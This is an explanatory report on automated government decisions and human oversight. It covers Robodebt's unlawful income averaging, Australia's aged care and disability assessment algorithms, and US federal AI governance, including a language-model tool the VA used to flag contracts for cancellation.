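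### From checking a mismatch to charging for it

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to DHS, while employers reported annual totals to the tax office. DHS had compared the two sets of figures for years, but a mismatch did not prove that it had overpaid anyone. For example, a student who worked all summer and claimed benefits only during term could correctly report zero earnings for every fortnight on benefits and still have a high annual total.

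Before 2015, a mismatch was therefore a reason to investigate. Each year DHS chose about 20,000 files with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If they could not resolve the mismatch, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records before DHS could claim a debt. Officers sometimes used an average, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient agreed it matched their real earnings.

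The government elected in 2013 wanted to reduce spending, and DHS proposed to review 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years. Its officers would have needed 43 years to review them at 20,000 a year. The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from these reviews.

To work at that speed, DHS stopped asking employers for details. It treated the annual total as enough evidence of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it, even though the work was sometimes five years in the past. Recipients had to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, gave an explanation DHS rejected, or agreed that the annual total was correct, the software spread the total evenly over the period the employer had given. It then calculated how much benefit the person should have received, and DHS demanded the difference plus a 10% penalty.

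The software needed little more than division and subtraction. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* includes lawyer Raymond Sun's comment that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. A clerk with a calculator could have done the same work, and in 2015 DHS ran a pilot and a manual version in which staff did much of it. The decisive changes were to what DHS accepted as evidence and who had to find it.

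### How averaging invents a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, or A$13,000 in total. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and claims benefit only then. She reports her income correctly and owes nothing. In this example, which uses simplified rates rather than the real Australian ones, benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight.

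| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Supposed overpayment | None, because she claimed no benefit | A$175 |

Averaging spreads the A$13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 in each. In the fortnights when she was out of work, she now appears to have earned A$350 more than the limit, so the system cuts her benefit by A$175 for each one. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of A$2,275, and the penalty raises it to A$2,502.50.

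If her employer had told the tax office exactly when she worked, the software would have put A$1,000 in each working fortnight and nothing in the rest, and calculated no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year. Exact dates would not have helped casual workers much anyway, since their hours could change every week. Even a more advanced system would have needed the payslips, because nobody can recover 26 fortnightly amounts from one annual total.

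The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford wrote about averaging in 2017. He recalled on Austaxpolicy that he had thought at the time that Centrelink "couldn't possibly have done that".

### The recipient becomes the investigator

In a 2017 report quoted in The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017), acting ombudsman Richard Glenn wrote that the new system had "effectively shifted complex fact finding" and data entry onto the people who received the letters. DHS had handed the second of the eight functions, gathering facts, to people less able to do it than its compliance officers. The officers could legally compel an employer to produce records, but recipients could only ask, and some employers had closed or refused to help. Centrelink's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

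DHS also made it hard to get help. It left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online, and it told its officers to send callers back to the website. The agency that collected Dutch traffic fines had left its number off penalty notices too. DHS's notices also did not explain how it had calculated a debt.

Many people never saw the first letter, since DHS wrote to former recipients at whatever address or online account it had on file. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact. The Royal Commission found these results alarming because they implied that about 60% of reviews would end in a probably inaccurate debt, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The actual share was higher, as DHS had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people by 27 January 2017, or 76% of those who had been through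 the online system.

Some of those people had replied to the letter, which asked them to confirm their employer and their earnings for the year. They confirmed the total because it was right. DHS did not warn them that it would then average that total over fortnights when they had not worked.

The old and new procedures differed most when people didn't reply. Before 2015, an officer who got no reply could still ask the person's employer. Under Robodebt, DHS instead assumed that the person's earnings were spread evenly, then deducted money from current benefits, took tax refunds or sent in debt collectors. An agency that sends a million letters will always get no reply to many of them, so its default action can matter more than how it treats the people who reply.

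### Warnings that led nowhere

The earliest warning came in late 2014, when DHS described its idea to the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy and law. DSS's in-house lawyers were concerned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and its policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, was told in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

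By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was required. The version that went to a Cabinet committee on 25 March still said, falsely, that DHS would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. The committee approved it. To make averaging lawful, Parliament would have had to change the basis of benefits that people had received years before. The Commission thought such a change would certainly have met opposition.

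The online system went fully live in September 2016, and DHS was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, matching the number of files its officers used to review in a year. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilots. By Christmas, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, the main body for welfare charities, had written to the minister to explain the averaging error.

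Staff had seen the problems too. In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned DHS to expect incorrect debts. According to a summary of the worker's allegations, officers could not check the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, took less than 15 minutes to dictate a reply, which did not address the incorrect debts. DHS publicly dismissed the claims, although it had needed to introduce a manual check. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says that another employee, Colleen Taylor, feared that others were misleading the head of the department about how much had changed, and emailed her.

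The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry that month. DSS obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that DHS could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law to support this. When the Ombudsman's office pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 opinion and said that DHS had since changed the plan to let people correct their figures. That was untrue, since the plan had always let people do this.

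The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) summarises Glenn's findings. He criticised the system's usability and transparency, and concluded that better planning and testing could have reduced many of the problems. In his report, he did not question whether averaging was legal and accepted that the system's rules captured the legal requirements. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, so the inquiry made Robodebt harder to stop.

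People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of its members cancelled debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. Under the departments' arrangements, DHS should have referred these rulings to DSS so that it could consider an appeal. Instead, DHS corrected the individual cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find them. The Dutch student's objection similarly corrects only her own grant, but DHS had a clear reason to limit the correction to individual cases.

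Outsiders kept raising the issue. In July 2017 a tax office director asked DHS for an assurance about how it was using tax data. The director wanted DHS to discuss the matter by the following week or stop using the data until it gave the assurance. The same month, the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference of administrative lawyers that averaging was unlawful. In 2018 a tribunal member reached the same conclusion, drawing on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor who had once sat on the tribunal. This ruling prompted DSS to ask an outside law firm for advice. The firm advised in a draft that the law did not allow averaging, but DSS neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it.

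Court challenges by two women ended the scheme in 2019. DHS recalculated the first woman's debt as zero, which could have ended her case without a ruling on averaging. But it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion, and he advised in September that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt. DHS settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish her debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer claim debts based on averaged income alone.

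By early 2017, DHS had complaints, staff reports, tribunal decisions and legal advice that all pointed to the same fault. But managers measured success by completed reviews and savings, and their 2016 reports to the minister left out what staff had told them. Each objection could be settled without changing the rule. The Ombudsman could have examined the rule, but relied on the departments for the history of the legal advice. Until the Federal Court cases, nobody outside the two departments had both the relevant facts and the power to make them stop.

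### Refunds, compensation and blame

The Commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and described dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. It also knew of several people who had died by suicide after DHS claimed debts from them. These deaths may have prompted internal reviews of those cases, but neither department substantially reviewed the scheme in response.

In 2020 the government promised to refund A$746 million to some 381,000 people and cancel another A$1.751 billion in debts. A class action, in which many people sue together, led to a further A$112 million, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021. This sum included legal costs, and the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes it as interest.

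Gordon Legal, the firm that led the class action, reopened the settlement after the Commission revealed how officials had misled investigators. The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, according to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page from Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS. The new settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

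Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered for this money. They will receive an average of about A$3,800. Robodebt affected an estimated 450,000 people, though some may not have been eligible. To receive compensation, people still had to notice a letter or message and respond by a deadline.

The scheme cost the government more than it recovered. The Commission estimated the net cost at A$565 million, according to *Robodebt*, an Australian Greens web page. The second settlement could almost double that cost.

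Establishing who was responsible took much longer. The Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in 2024 to take no action. An official inspector then found that the anti-corruption commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a different person reconsidered the decision. The anti-corruption commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

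The investigation cleared the other four, including former prime minister Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of DHS. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because courts could not use key admissions people had made to the investigators. A separate public service inquiry had led to fines and demotions in 2024.

Finland's requirement to name the people responsible for testing and monitoring might have sped some of this up. It would also have forced someone to write down the averaging rule and sign a statement that it was lawful. Officials who were willing to leave averaging out of a Cabinet paper might have signed that statement too, but they would have found it harder to argue later that they hadn't known.

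### What the Commission recommended

Two of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal directly with automation. The Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. Under this framework, agencies would have to give people a clear way to seek review, explain in plain language how an automated process works, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The Commission also asked the government to consider creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

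An auditor of this kind could easily repeat the Ombudsman's mistake, because the Commission wanted it to examine technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use, but did not list lawfulness. Publishing the rules would help more, although by the end of 2016 critics already understood averaging well enough to explain it to the minister, and DHS had little reason to listen to them.

Several less prominent recommendations address that problem better. Proposals to Cabinet should say whether they need a change in the law, with any legal advice attached. If a department leaves legal advice in draft, it should record why within three months. Services Australia should identify tribunal rulings that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior officials, and the tribunal's successor should publish such rulings. Departments should be legally required to help the Ombudsman, and managers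 should have a process for reviewing feedback from frontline staff.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has carried out the reforms to budget proposals and to how agencies deal with the Ombudsman. Progress on automation has been slower. An April 2026 opinion piece in The New Daily complained that nothing had changed on either of the two main recommendations. A later section covers the laws proposed since. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes. That seems right, since a government that badly wants savings can put the same pressure on new officials.

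### Would a person in each case have prevented it?

Sun summarised the Commission's report as saying that "There should have been a human in the loop". In its formal response, the Australian Government similarly promised to put people back at the centre of human services. The old procedure supports this view. When an officer had to investigate every debt, DHS asked employers for evidence before it demanded money, and it could pursue only about 20,000 files a year. An officer who made a bad assumption would have harmed far fewer people than software that sent 20,000 letters a week.

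But the manual version in 2015 also used annual totals if the recipient did not respond. Assigning an employee to the file did not help if DHS expected them to apply the same rule. The Dutch grant officers who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal would have approved these debts just as quickly.

An older error in the same welfare system is stronger evidence that the rule itself was to blame. Klapdor's *Miscalculation*, a briefing from Australia's Parliamentary Library, describes a practice called *income apportionment*. When it was unclear exactly when a person had earned income, officials reviewing the case spread it across two or more benefit fortnights, which the law did not allow. The practice dates back to at least 1991, and the department could not establish when or why it began. It may have affected 5.3 million debts, worth A$4.3 billion in total and owed by 2.9 million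 people.

Some people caught up in Robodebt did send payslips or bank statements, which often gave officials much better information than an annual total. Klapdor thinks DHS probably used apportionment to calculate many of their debts, so people who had done everything the letter asked might still have received an unlawful bill.

Apportionment's errors seem smaller than Robodebt's, because it moves earnings only between neighbouring periods, while Robodebt could move them across a whole year. In one worked example in the briefing, apportionment creates a false overpayment of A$62.70 over two fortnights. The A$4.3 billion is also the full value of the affected debts, not the amount by which they were wrong. Most of the debts that Services Australia recalculated in a sample went down, but in most cases it no longer had enough information to recalculate.

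Having an official review each case would therefore have prevented much of Robodebt's harm only if the official had the time and authority to get the missing facts, and DHS had waited for them before claiming a debt. An official who merely approved the averaged income would have added little. Even a careful investigator with every payslip could have applied an unlawful method for years, as officials did with apportionment. Lawyers, courts or auditors have to find that kind of error by examining the rule, and then someone has to apply the correction to every affected file.

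DHS could have tested averaging before it sent any letters. Its officers had already reviewed about 20,000 files for each of the years in question, and in many of them they would have obtained pay records from employers. The department could have applied the averaging rule to a few hundred of those files and compared the results with the officers' findings. Overpayment was most likely in these cases, so averaging should have done better on them than on the rest. If it had produced false debts even in these cases, DHS would have had good reason to stop.

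## Australia's aged care and disability reforms: may a machine use discretion?

Robodebt's averaging rule had no basis in law, so Australia's later reforms wrote automation into legislation. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the funding level for older people who need ongoing care at home, and the official who signs the decision is not allowed to change that level. In 2026 Parliament passed a disability bill that, as introduced, allowed computers to exercise discretion.

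### From a home visit to a funding level

The Integrated Assessment Tool is a digital questionnaire for people seeking government-funded aged care. An assessor asks about the person's health, mobility and daily life, usually in the person's home, and enters the answers. The tool includes 11 established clinical tests, which the assessor uses where they apply.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released on request, describe a three-step calculation. The algorithm works out what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs, and then adjusts for "compounding factors" that complicate their situation. It assigns the person a level in Support at Home, the main home care programme, or a place in a separate home support programme, or finds them ineligible for either.

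The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two steps. The third uses regression equations, which are formulas whose weights come from statistical analysis of past cases. The Rules do not include these equations, so an older person could not have checked their own result from the Rules alone.

The equations came from a three-month trial in 2023, which collected 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, a firm the department hired to review the data, found that fewer than 3% of people had completed the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because most did not need them. That is at most 660 people per scale, so any equation that relied on these scales would be least certain for people with those problems. The firm thought it prudent to run a system like this for a while before it affected anyone's funding. The firm did not examine whether the system worked well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

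### How assessors lost the override

In May 2025, official guidance still allowed assessors to adjust the tool's result, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site. On 31 October, the day before the new Aged Care Act took effect, the department issued a manual that stopped assessors from adjusting results for ongoing home care. They could still override the result to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but could no longer move someone from level 3 to level 4.

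The department's reason was that the Rules prescribe the criteria for each funding level and, in its view, leave nobody free to approve a different one. The algorithm therefore exercises no discretion over the level, because the Rules removed it, much as Dutch law removed prosecutors' discretion over speeding fines. Assessors still use some judgement in the questionnaire, such as when they decide how to record a woman who can shower by herself only on good days.

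Before the department telephoned the assessment organisations with the news, its officials prepared answers to likely questions. One was how anyone would know the algorithm was right if assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement. The suggested answer cited the 22,000 trial assessments. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that assessors could override the algorithm during the trial. The trial therefore did not test the arrangement the department was introducing.

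The override button stayed on the screen because assessors needed it for other kinds of care. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the organisations under their contracts.

### What the complaints can show

Some people asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened, then received a lower level than before. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, an industry body, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results. These examples justify investigating the problem, but they don't show how common it is.

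Sam Rae, the aged care minister, replied in an interview that fewer than half a per cent of 180,000 assessments had led to a request for review (Aged Care Insite, *Minister defends new aged care tool amid rising concerns*). A Senate inquiry later heard of 834 requests. As with Dutch traffic fines, a low number of challenges is weak evidence of accuracy. If the tool had misclassified 5% of those 180,000 people, or 9,000, the 834 requests would amount to fewer than one for every ten people misclassified.

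At one hearing, officials said they had finalised 181 of about 800 requests for review and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. This figure doesn't measure the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are not typical applicants and the reviewers had limited powers. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, explains in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026) that a reviewer can only assess the person again and put the new answers through the same tool. A review could therefore correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but not a fault in the algorithm.

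Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. But errors in different tests can also cancel out, so we can't judge the accuracy of the final result from the number of tests. The article's stronger objection is that no study has measured how well these assessments predict the services people go on to need.

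The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026 and reported on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's findings that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with the two Robodebt recommendations on automation. The Ombudsman also found that current law gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate, and recommended a law allowing the officials who make the final decision to replace a result.

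The Ombudsman also said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was *not* a black box. The official was describing the mathematics, but even a simple equation is a black box to people who can't see it. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use this information to reproduce a result.

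The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The department cites the trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it used to improve the algorithm. A more direct test would be to have experienced assessors classify a random sample of people without seeing the tool's answer, then examine the cases where they disagreed with it.

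### Discretion, judgement and a state of mind

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funded support for 774,456 Australians in March 2026. In May the government introduced a bill to slow the scheme's growth and permit automated decisions. Computers could make "evaluative determinations", according to the bill's explanatory memorandum, which iTnews quotes in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The term covers "a discretion being exercised", an "evaluative judgement" being made, or "a state of mind" being formed, which are three different things in administrative law.

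One amendment to the same bill gives the head of the agency that runs the NDIS discretion to reduce a person's funding if they have received compensation elsewhere. Two careful officials could lawfully make different choices on the same file. Courts also expect an official with discretion to consider the particular case rather than simply apply a policy to everyone.

An *evaluative judgement* is a decision about whether the facts meet a loose standard. The NDIS pays for supports that are "reasonable and necessary", and deciding whether a support qualifies involves weighing value for money, likely benefit and how much help the family can be expected to give. Applying the standard to someone's life is difficult, but an official who finds that a support fails it has no further choice about whether to fund it.

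A *state of mind* matters because many statutes allow an official to act only if he or she "is satisfied" or "believes" that something is true. If someone challenges the decision, a court can ask whether the official formed that view and had a proper basis for it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), most of the judges in an Australian federal appeal held that a computer-generated letter about a tax debt was not a decision, because no official had reached the conclusion it announced. The NDIS bill addresses this problem by letting a computer's determination take the place of the official's state of mind. A court would then need the program's rules, inputs and records, because it would have nobody to question about the reasoning.

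Australia's aged care Rules leave no discretion over the funding level, while its disability bill keeps discretion in the law and lets a machine exercise it, which Finland's law forbids.

Parliament has since passed the bill with amendments. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises those that the government moved in the Senate. They mostly concern fraud, debts and people who need round-the-clock care, and the summary lists none on automation. One responds to a problem familiar from Robodebt: the agency must now tell people that a debt exists and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money.

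A new way of planning support begins on 1 April 2027. From 1 January 2028, a standardised assessment of what a person can do will determine who may join the scheme. No one has therefore yet seen how machines would exercise discretion under these arrangements.

### The government's case and the critics' case

The government's main argument is that people with similar abilities and needs should receive the same funding, whichever assessor visits them. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (June 2026), Rae also made arguments about speed and cost. Rae said that under the old system, some people had waited ten months for an assessment while A$4 billion went unspent.

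Consistency is a real benefit, especially for people who are less good at arguing their case. But the algorithm will also treat two people alike when their only differences are ones the questionnaire does not record. The argument about speed is weaker, because an assessor still has to visit and fill in the questionnaire, and letting her disagree with the result would add little time. According to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, before the ban on overrides took effect. Their average wait was 53.5 days, not counting assessments in hospital.

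Cost is probably the harder issue. Aged care funding is limited, so if assessors often raised people's levels, others might wait longer or the government would have to pay more. The government wants to reduce the disability scheme's projected annual spending from more than A$70 billion to around A$55 billion by 2030. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026) also reports the government's early modelling, which projects about 600,000 participants by the end of the decade instead of well over 900,000. Most of the savings come from other parts of the reforms, such as tighter eligibility. Still, an agency under pressure to save money has less reason to look for mistakes that leave people with too little support.

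Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and his colleague Sarah Sacher set out the critics' case in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026). They accept that people do not always make better decisions than machines, and they are less concerned about automating simple calculations. The government had spoken of automating "low-value, routine claims" that meet clearly defined criteria. But the bill's wording was much broader and would have allowed a computer to decide whether a person could join the scheme and what support they needed.

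This criticism seems right. If the government wanted to automate only routine claims, it could have limited the power to them. The bill instead required guidance on automated decisions without specifying what the guidance had to contain.

Santow and Sacher also argue that a computer cannot replace human judgement where there is no single right answer. This is less persuasive as a claim about what machines can do, because current AI models can read a long file, weigh several factors and write reasons, and officials can also judge poorly. The stronger objection is that someone must be able to examine and change the machine's choice, and the bill made this harder. At present, a more senior officer reviews important NDIS decisions on request. For automated decisions, the bill replaced this review with a power for the head of the agency to intervene when he or she saw fit. Santow and Sacher note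 that in immigration, officials use a comparable power only in highly exceptional cases.

### A man whose neighbour is moving away

A hypothetical case shows why it matters when a person can step in and what powers they have. A widower of 82 applies for home care. He can wash and dress, but he cannot cook safely or manage his medicines. A neighbour does both for him every evening but is moving away in six weeks. Suppose the questionnaire records the help he has now but has no place to note that it will soon end. The assessor answers every question correctly, and the algorithm counts these needs as met and assigns him level 3, although the assessor believes he will need level 5.

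If an override is allowed at the first decision, the assessor writes down why level 3 is wrong and the official who makes the decision approves level 5. The man doesn't have to do anything. The department also has a record of the reason, and if assessors keep giving the same reason, the department can add a question about help that is due to end.

If his only remedy is an appeal, he receives a letter giving him level 3 and has 28 days to ask for a review in writing. He must first realise that the level is too low, which is hard while the neighbour is still cooking his dinner. If he asks, the reviewer finds all the answers correct and runs the tool again, which gives him level 3 again. A review can take up to 90 days, according to Chaney's paper, and by then the neighbour would be gone. He could then apply for a new assessment, but at the October 2025 average he would wait more than seven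 weeks for it, with nobody to cook or check his tablets.

An appeal to someone who could make a fresh decision would help him more, but the help might still come late, and only people who appealed would benefit. Chaney warns that in the disability scheme, even the tribunal that hears appeals could only order another assessment and another run of the tool.

An override depends on the assessor noticing the problem, and another assessor might have accepted level 3. Assessors could also replace correct results with wrong ones, as reviewers in the experiments sometimes did. The department could allow overrides only on the basis of facts the form leaves out, and compare how often different organisations use them. People would still need a way to appeal when the assessor and the algorithm were both wrong.

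### The remedies on offer

The department first responded by letting assessors reopen and amend an assessment. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that sector experts saw this as a way to avoid restoring the override. Editing would help someone whose answers were wrong, but the widower's are accurate, so his assessor could get him level 5 only by recording that the neighbour had already left. The department would then have a false record and no sign that the questionnaire had missed anything.

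On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, against the government's votes. Under the bill, the tool would "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement, and assessors could replace a result that understated someone's needs or priority. This would help the widower, but overrides that only raise people's levels would also add to costs. Rae promised a separate form of human oversight the same day (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government now expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, but the widower might not qualify, because it is common for a neighbour to move house.

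Both remedies apply only to aged care. The Attorney-General has the task of developing a framework to regulate automated decisions across the federal government. Its stated aim is fair, accurate and transparent decision-making, but that doesn't settle whether an official could override a result or whether a reviewer could make a fresh decision. Transparency alone would be an improvement. In January 2026 the information commissioner's office reported that, of the 23 agencies it studied, all authorised by law to automate decisions, only four disclosed on their websites that they did so.

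Chaney's private member's bill is more definite. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that it would mainly require agencies to be open about where they use automation, have humans oversee high-risk decisions with the power to override them, and give people a fast right of review. Her policy paper, the basis for the bill, adds that an outside reviewer should be able to remake a high-risk decision without using the tool again. The paper also covers software that follows fixed rules, whereas the government's existing policy on responsible AI applies only to AI and so misses most automated decisions, including those in aged care.

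| Remedy | Who could change a result | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate's aged care bill | The assessor, at the first decision | Passed the Senate on 2 July, but not law |
| Government's aged care review route | A reviewer, in exceptional circumstances | Due to begin in January 2027 |
| Government's general framework | Not yet specified | Assigned to the Attorney-General |
| Chaney's bill | An official for high-risk decisions, with a right of review afterwards | Introduced on 7 September |

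The government has a majority in the lower house, so neither the Senate's bill nor Chaney's can become law without its support. According to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026), a Senate committee was still calling in late November for immediate legislation to restore the aged care override. An independent review of the aged care algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

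Chaney's paper proposes requiring a person to check high-risk decisions. If an official spent half an hour a year on each of the NDIS's 774,456 participants, the work would take about 387,000 hours, or some 240 people working 1,600 hours each. Employing them would be a small expense for a scheme that costs tens of billions of dollars a year. However, half an hour would be enough only if someone who had met the participant had already recorded what the questionnaire left out.

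## US federal agencies: more AI and fewer people to check it

An agency can have people check its automated decisions only if it can hire and keep them. Since 2025 the US government has pressed its agencies to use more AI while cutting the workforce that could check it.

*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025. That was 69% more than in 2024 and five times the number in 2023. Agencies compile their own inventories of these uses, and clearer instructions probably explain some of the growth. The inventories leave out AI used through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk ran in early 2025. Among the uses for which agencies reported a stage of development, nearly 60% were pilots or not yet in operation,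 so there will probably be much more to check in a few years.

As agencies used more AI, they slowed their hiring of people with AI skills. Federal job listings that mentioned AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, but between the start of 2025 and April 2026 agencies advertised only 160 full-time posts that explicitly required AI expertise. Some recent recruits were still on probation when the cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss. The cuts also affected the people whose work AI is supposed to help with. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and benefits for former members of the armed forces, had nearly 500,000 staff in 2025. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that officials were working towards cutting about 80,000 of them. That figure was a planning target, so it doesn't show how many people left.

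### What the budget office requires

The main rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, safety or access to benefits. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees it.

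Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Before launch, the agency must test the system and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the results, train the operators and take feedback from users and the public. It must provide human oversight "suitable" for the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

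The memorandum doesn't require a person to approve each decision or set a share of cases for people to check, so an agency could comply by keeping a human on the loop. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The memorandum doesn't require OMB to publish a total, so anyone who wants to count the waivers has to check each agency's website.

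Compliance looks poor so far. Agencies classed 445 AI uses as high-impact in 2025, and Brookings found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing risk. The safeguards may still have been in place, and the inventories covered the year before the deadline. But outsiders, and quite possibly OMB, can't tell whether a safeguard is missing or just unreported.

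The higher-risk classification is also debatable. Among uses that Brookings could match across both years, agencies had removed 32 from the higher-risk category, including a tool that sorts threats for FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of these removals by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. That may be true of a sorting tool, but the tool can still determine which threat an agent reads about first.

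The VA's inspector general found that clinical staff had received generative AI chat tools without proper oversight, which limited the department's ability to monitor errors and created "risks for patient safety", FedScoop reported. The study ran from October 2025 to February 2026, before the April deadline, but staff were already using the tools.

### Two thousand contracts to cancel

The VA had already tried using AI on a larger administrative job. In February 2025 a presidential order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined the DOGE team there on 17 March. He finished the first version of a tool for reviewing the contracts the next day.

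The tool put each contract through a general-purpose language model twice. In the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract number and value. In the second, if the work did not directly support patient care or staff could easily do it themselves, the model labelled the contract "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel it. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. ProPublica, which obtained the code, reports that Lavingia had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it.

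The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and public databases held the correct figures. A newer model that read the whole document would probably avoid most of these mistakes.

Its errors of judgement came more from the instructions. In one case the model recorded every detail of a contract as "not found", treated the work as administrative anyway, and flagged it. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could do the work, although the VA had a hiring freeze. ProPublica also noticed that the prompt's corrections for past mistakes were all for flagging too few contracts.

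VA employees then reviewed the list. Lavingia says no contract ended without human review, and the VA says its contracting experts and senior staff looked at each decision several times. The reviewers were government employees, not contractors with a share of the savings, but their department was planning large job cuts. Staff told ProPublica that when DOGE questioned contracts earlier that year, they sometimes had only hours to defend them. One internal email limited the defence to 255 characters, or about two sentences. Those limits predate the tool and may not have applied to its list. Many employees also couldn't see who made the final decision on a contract, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for the result.

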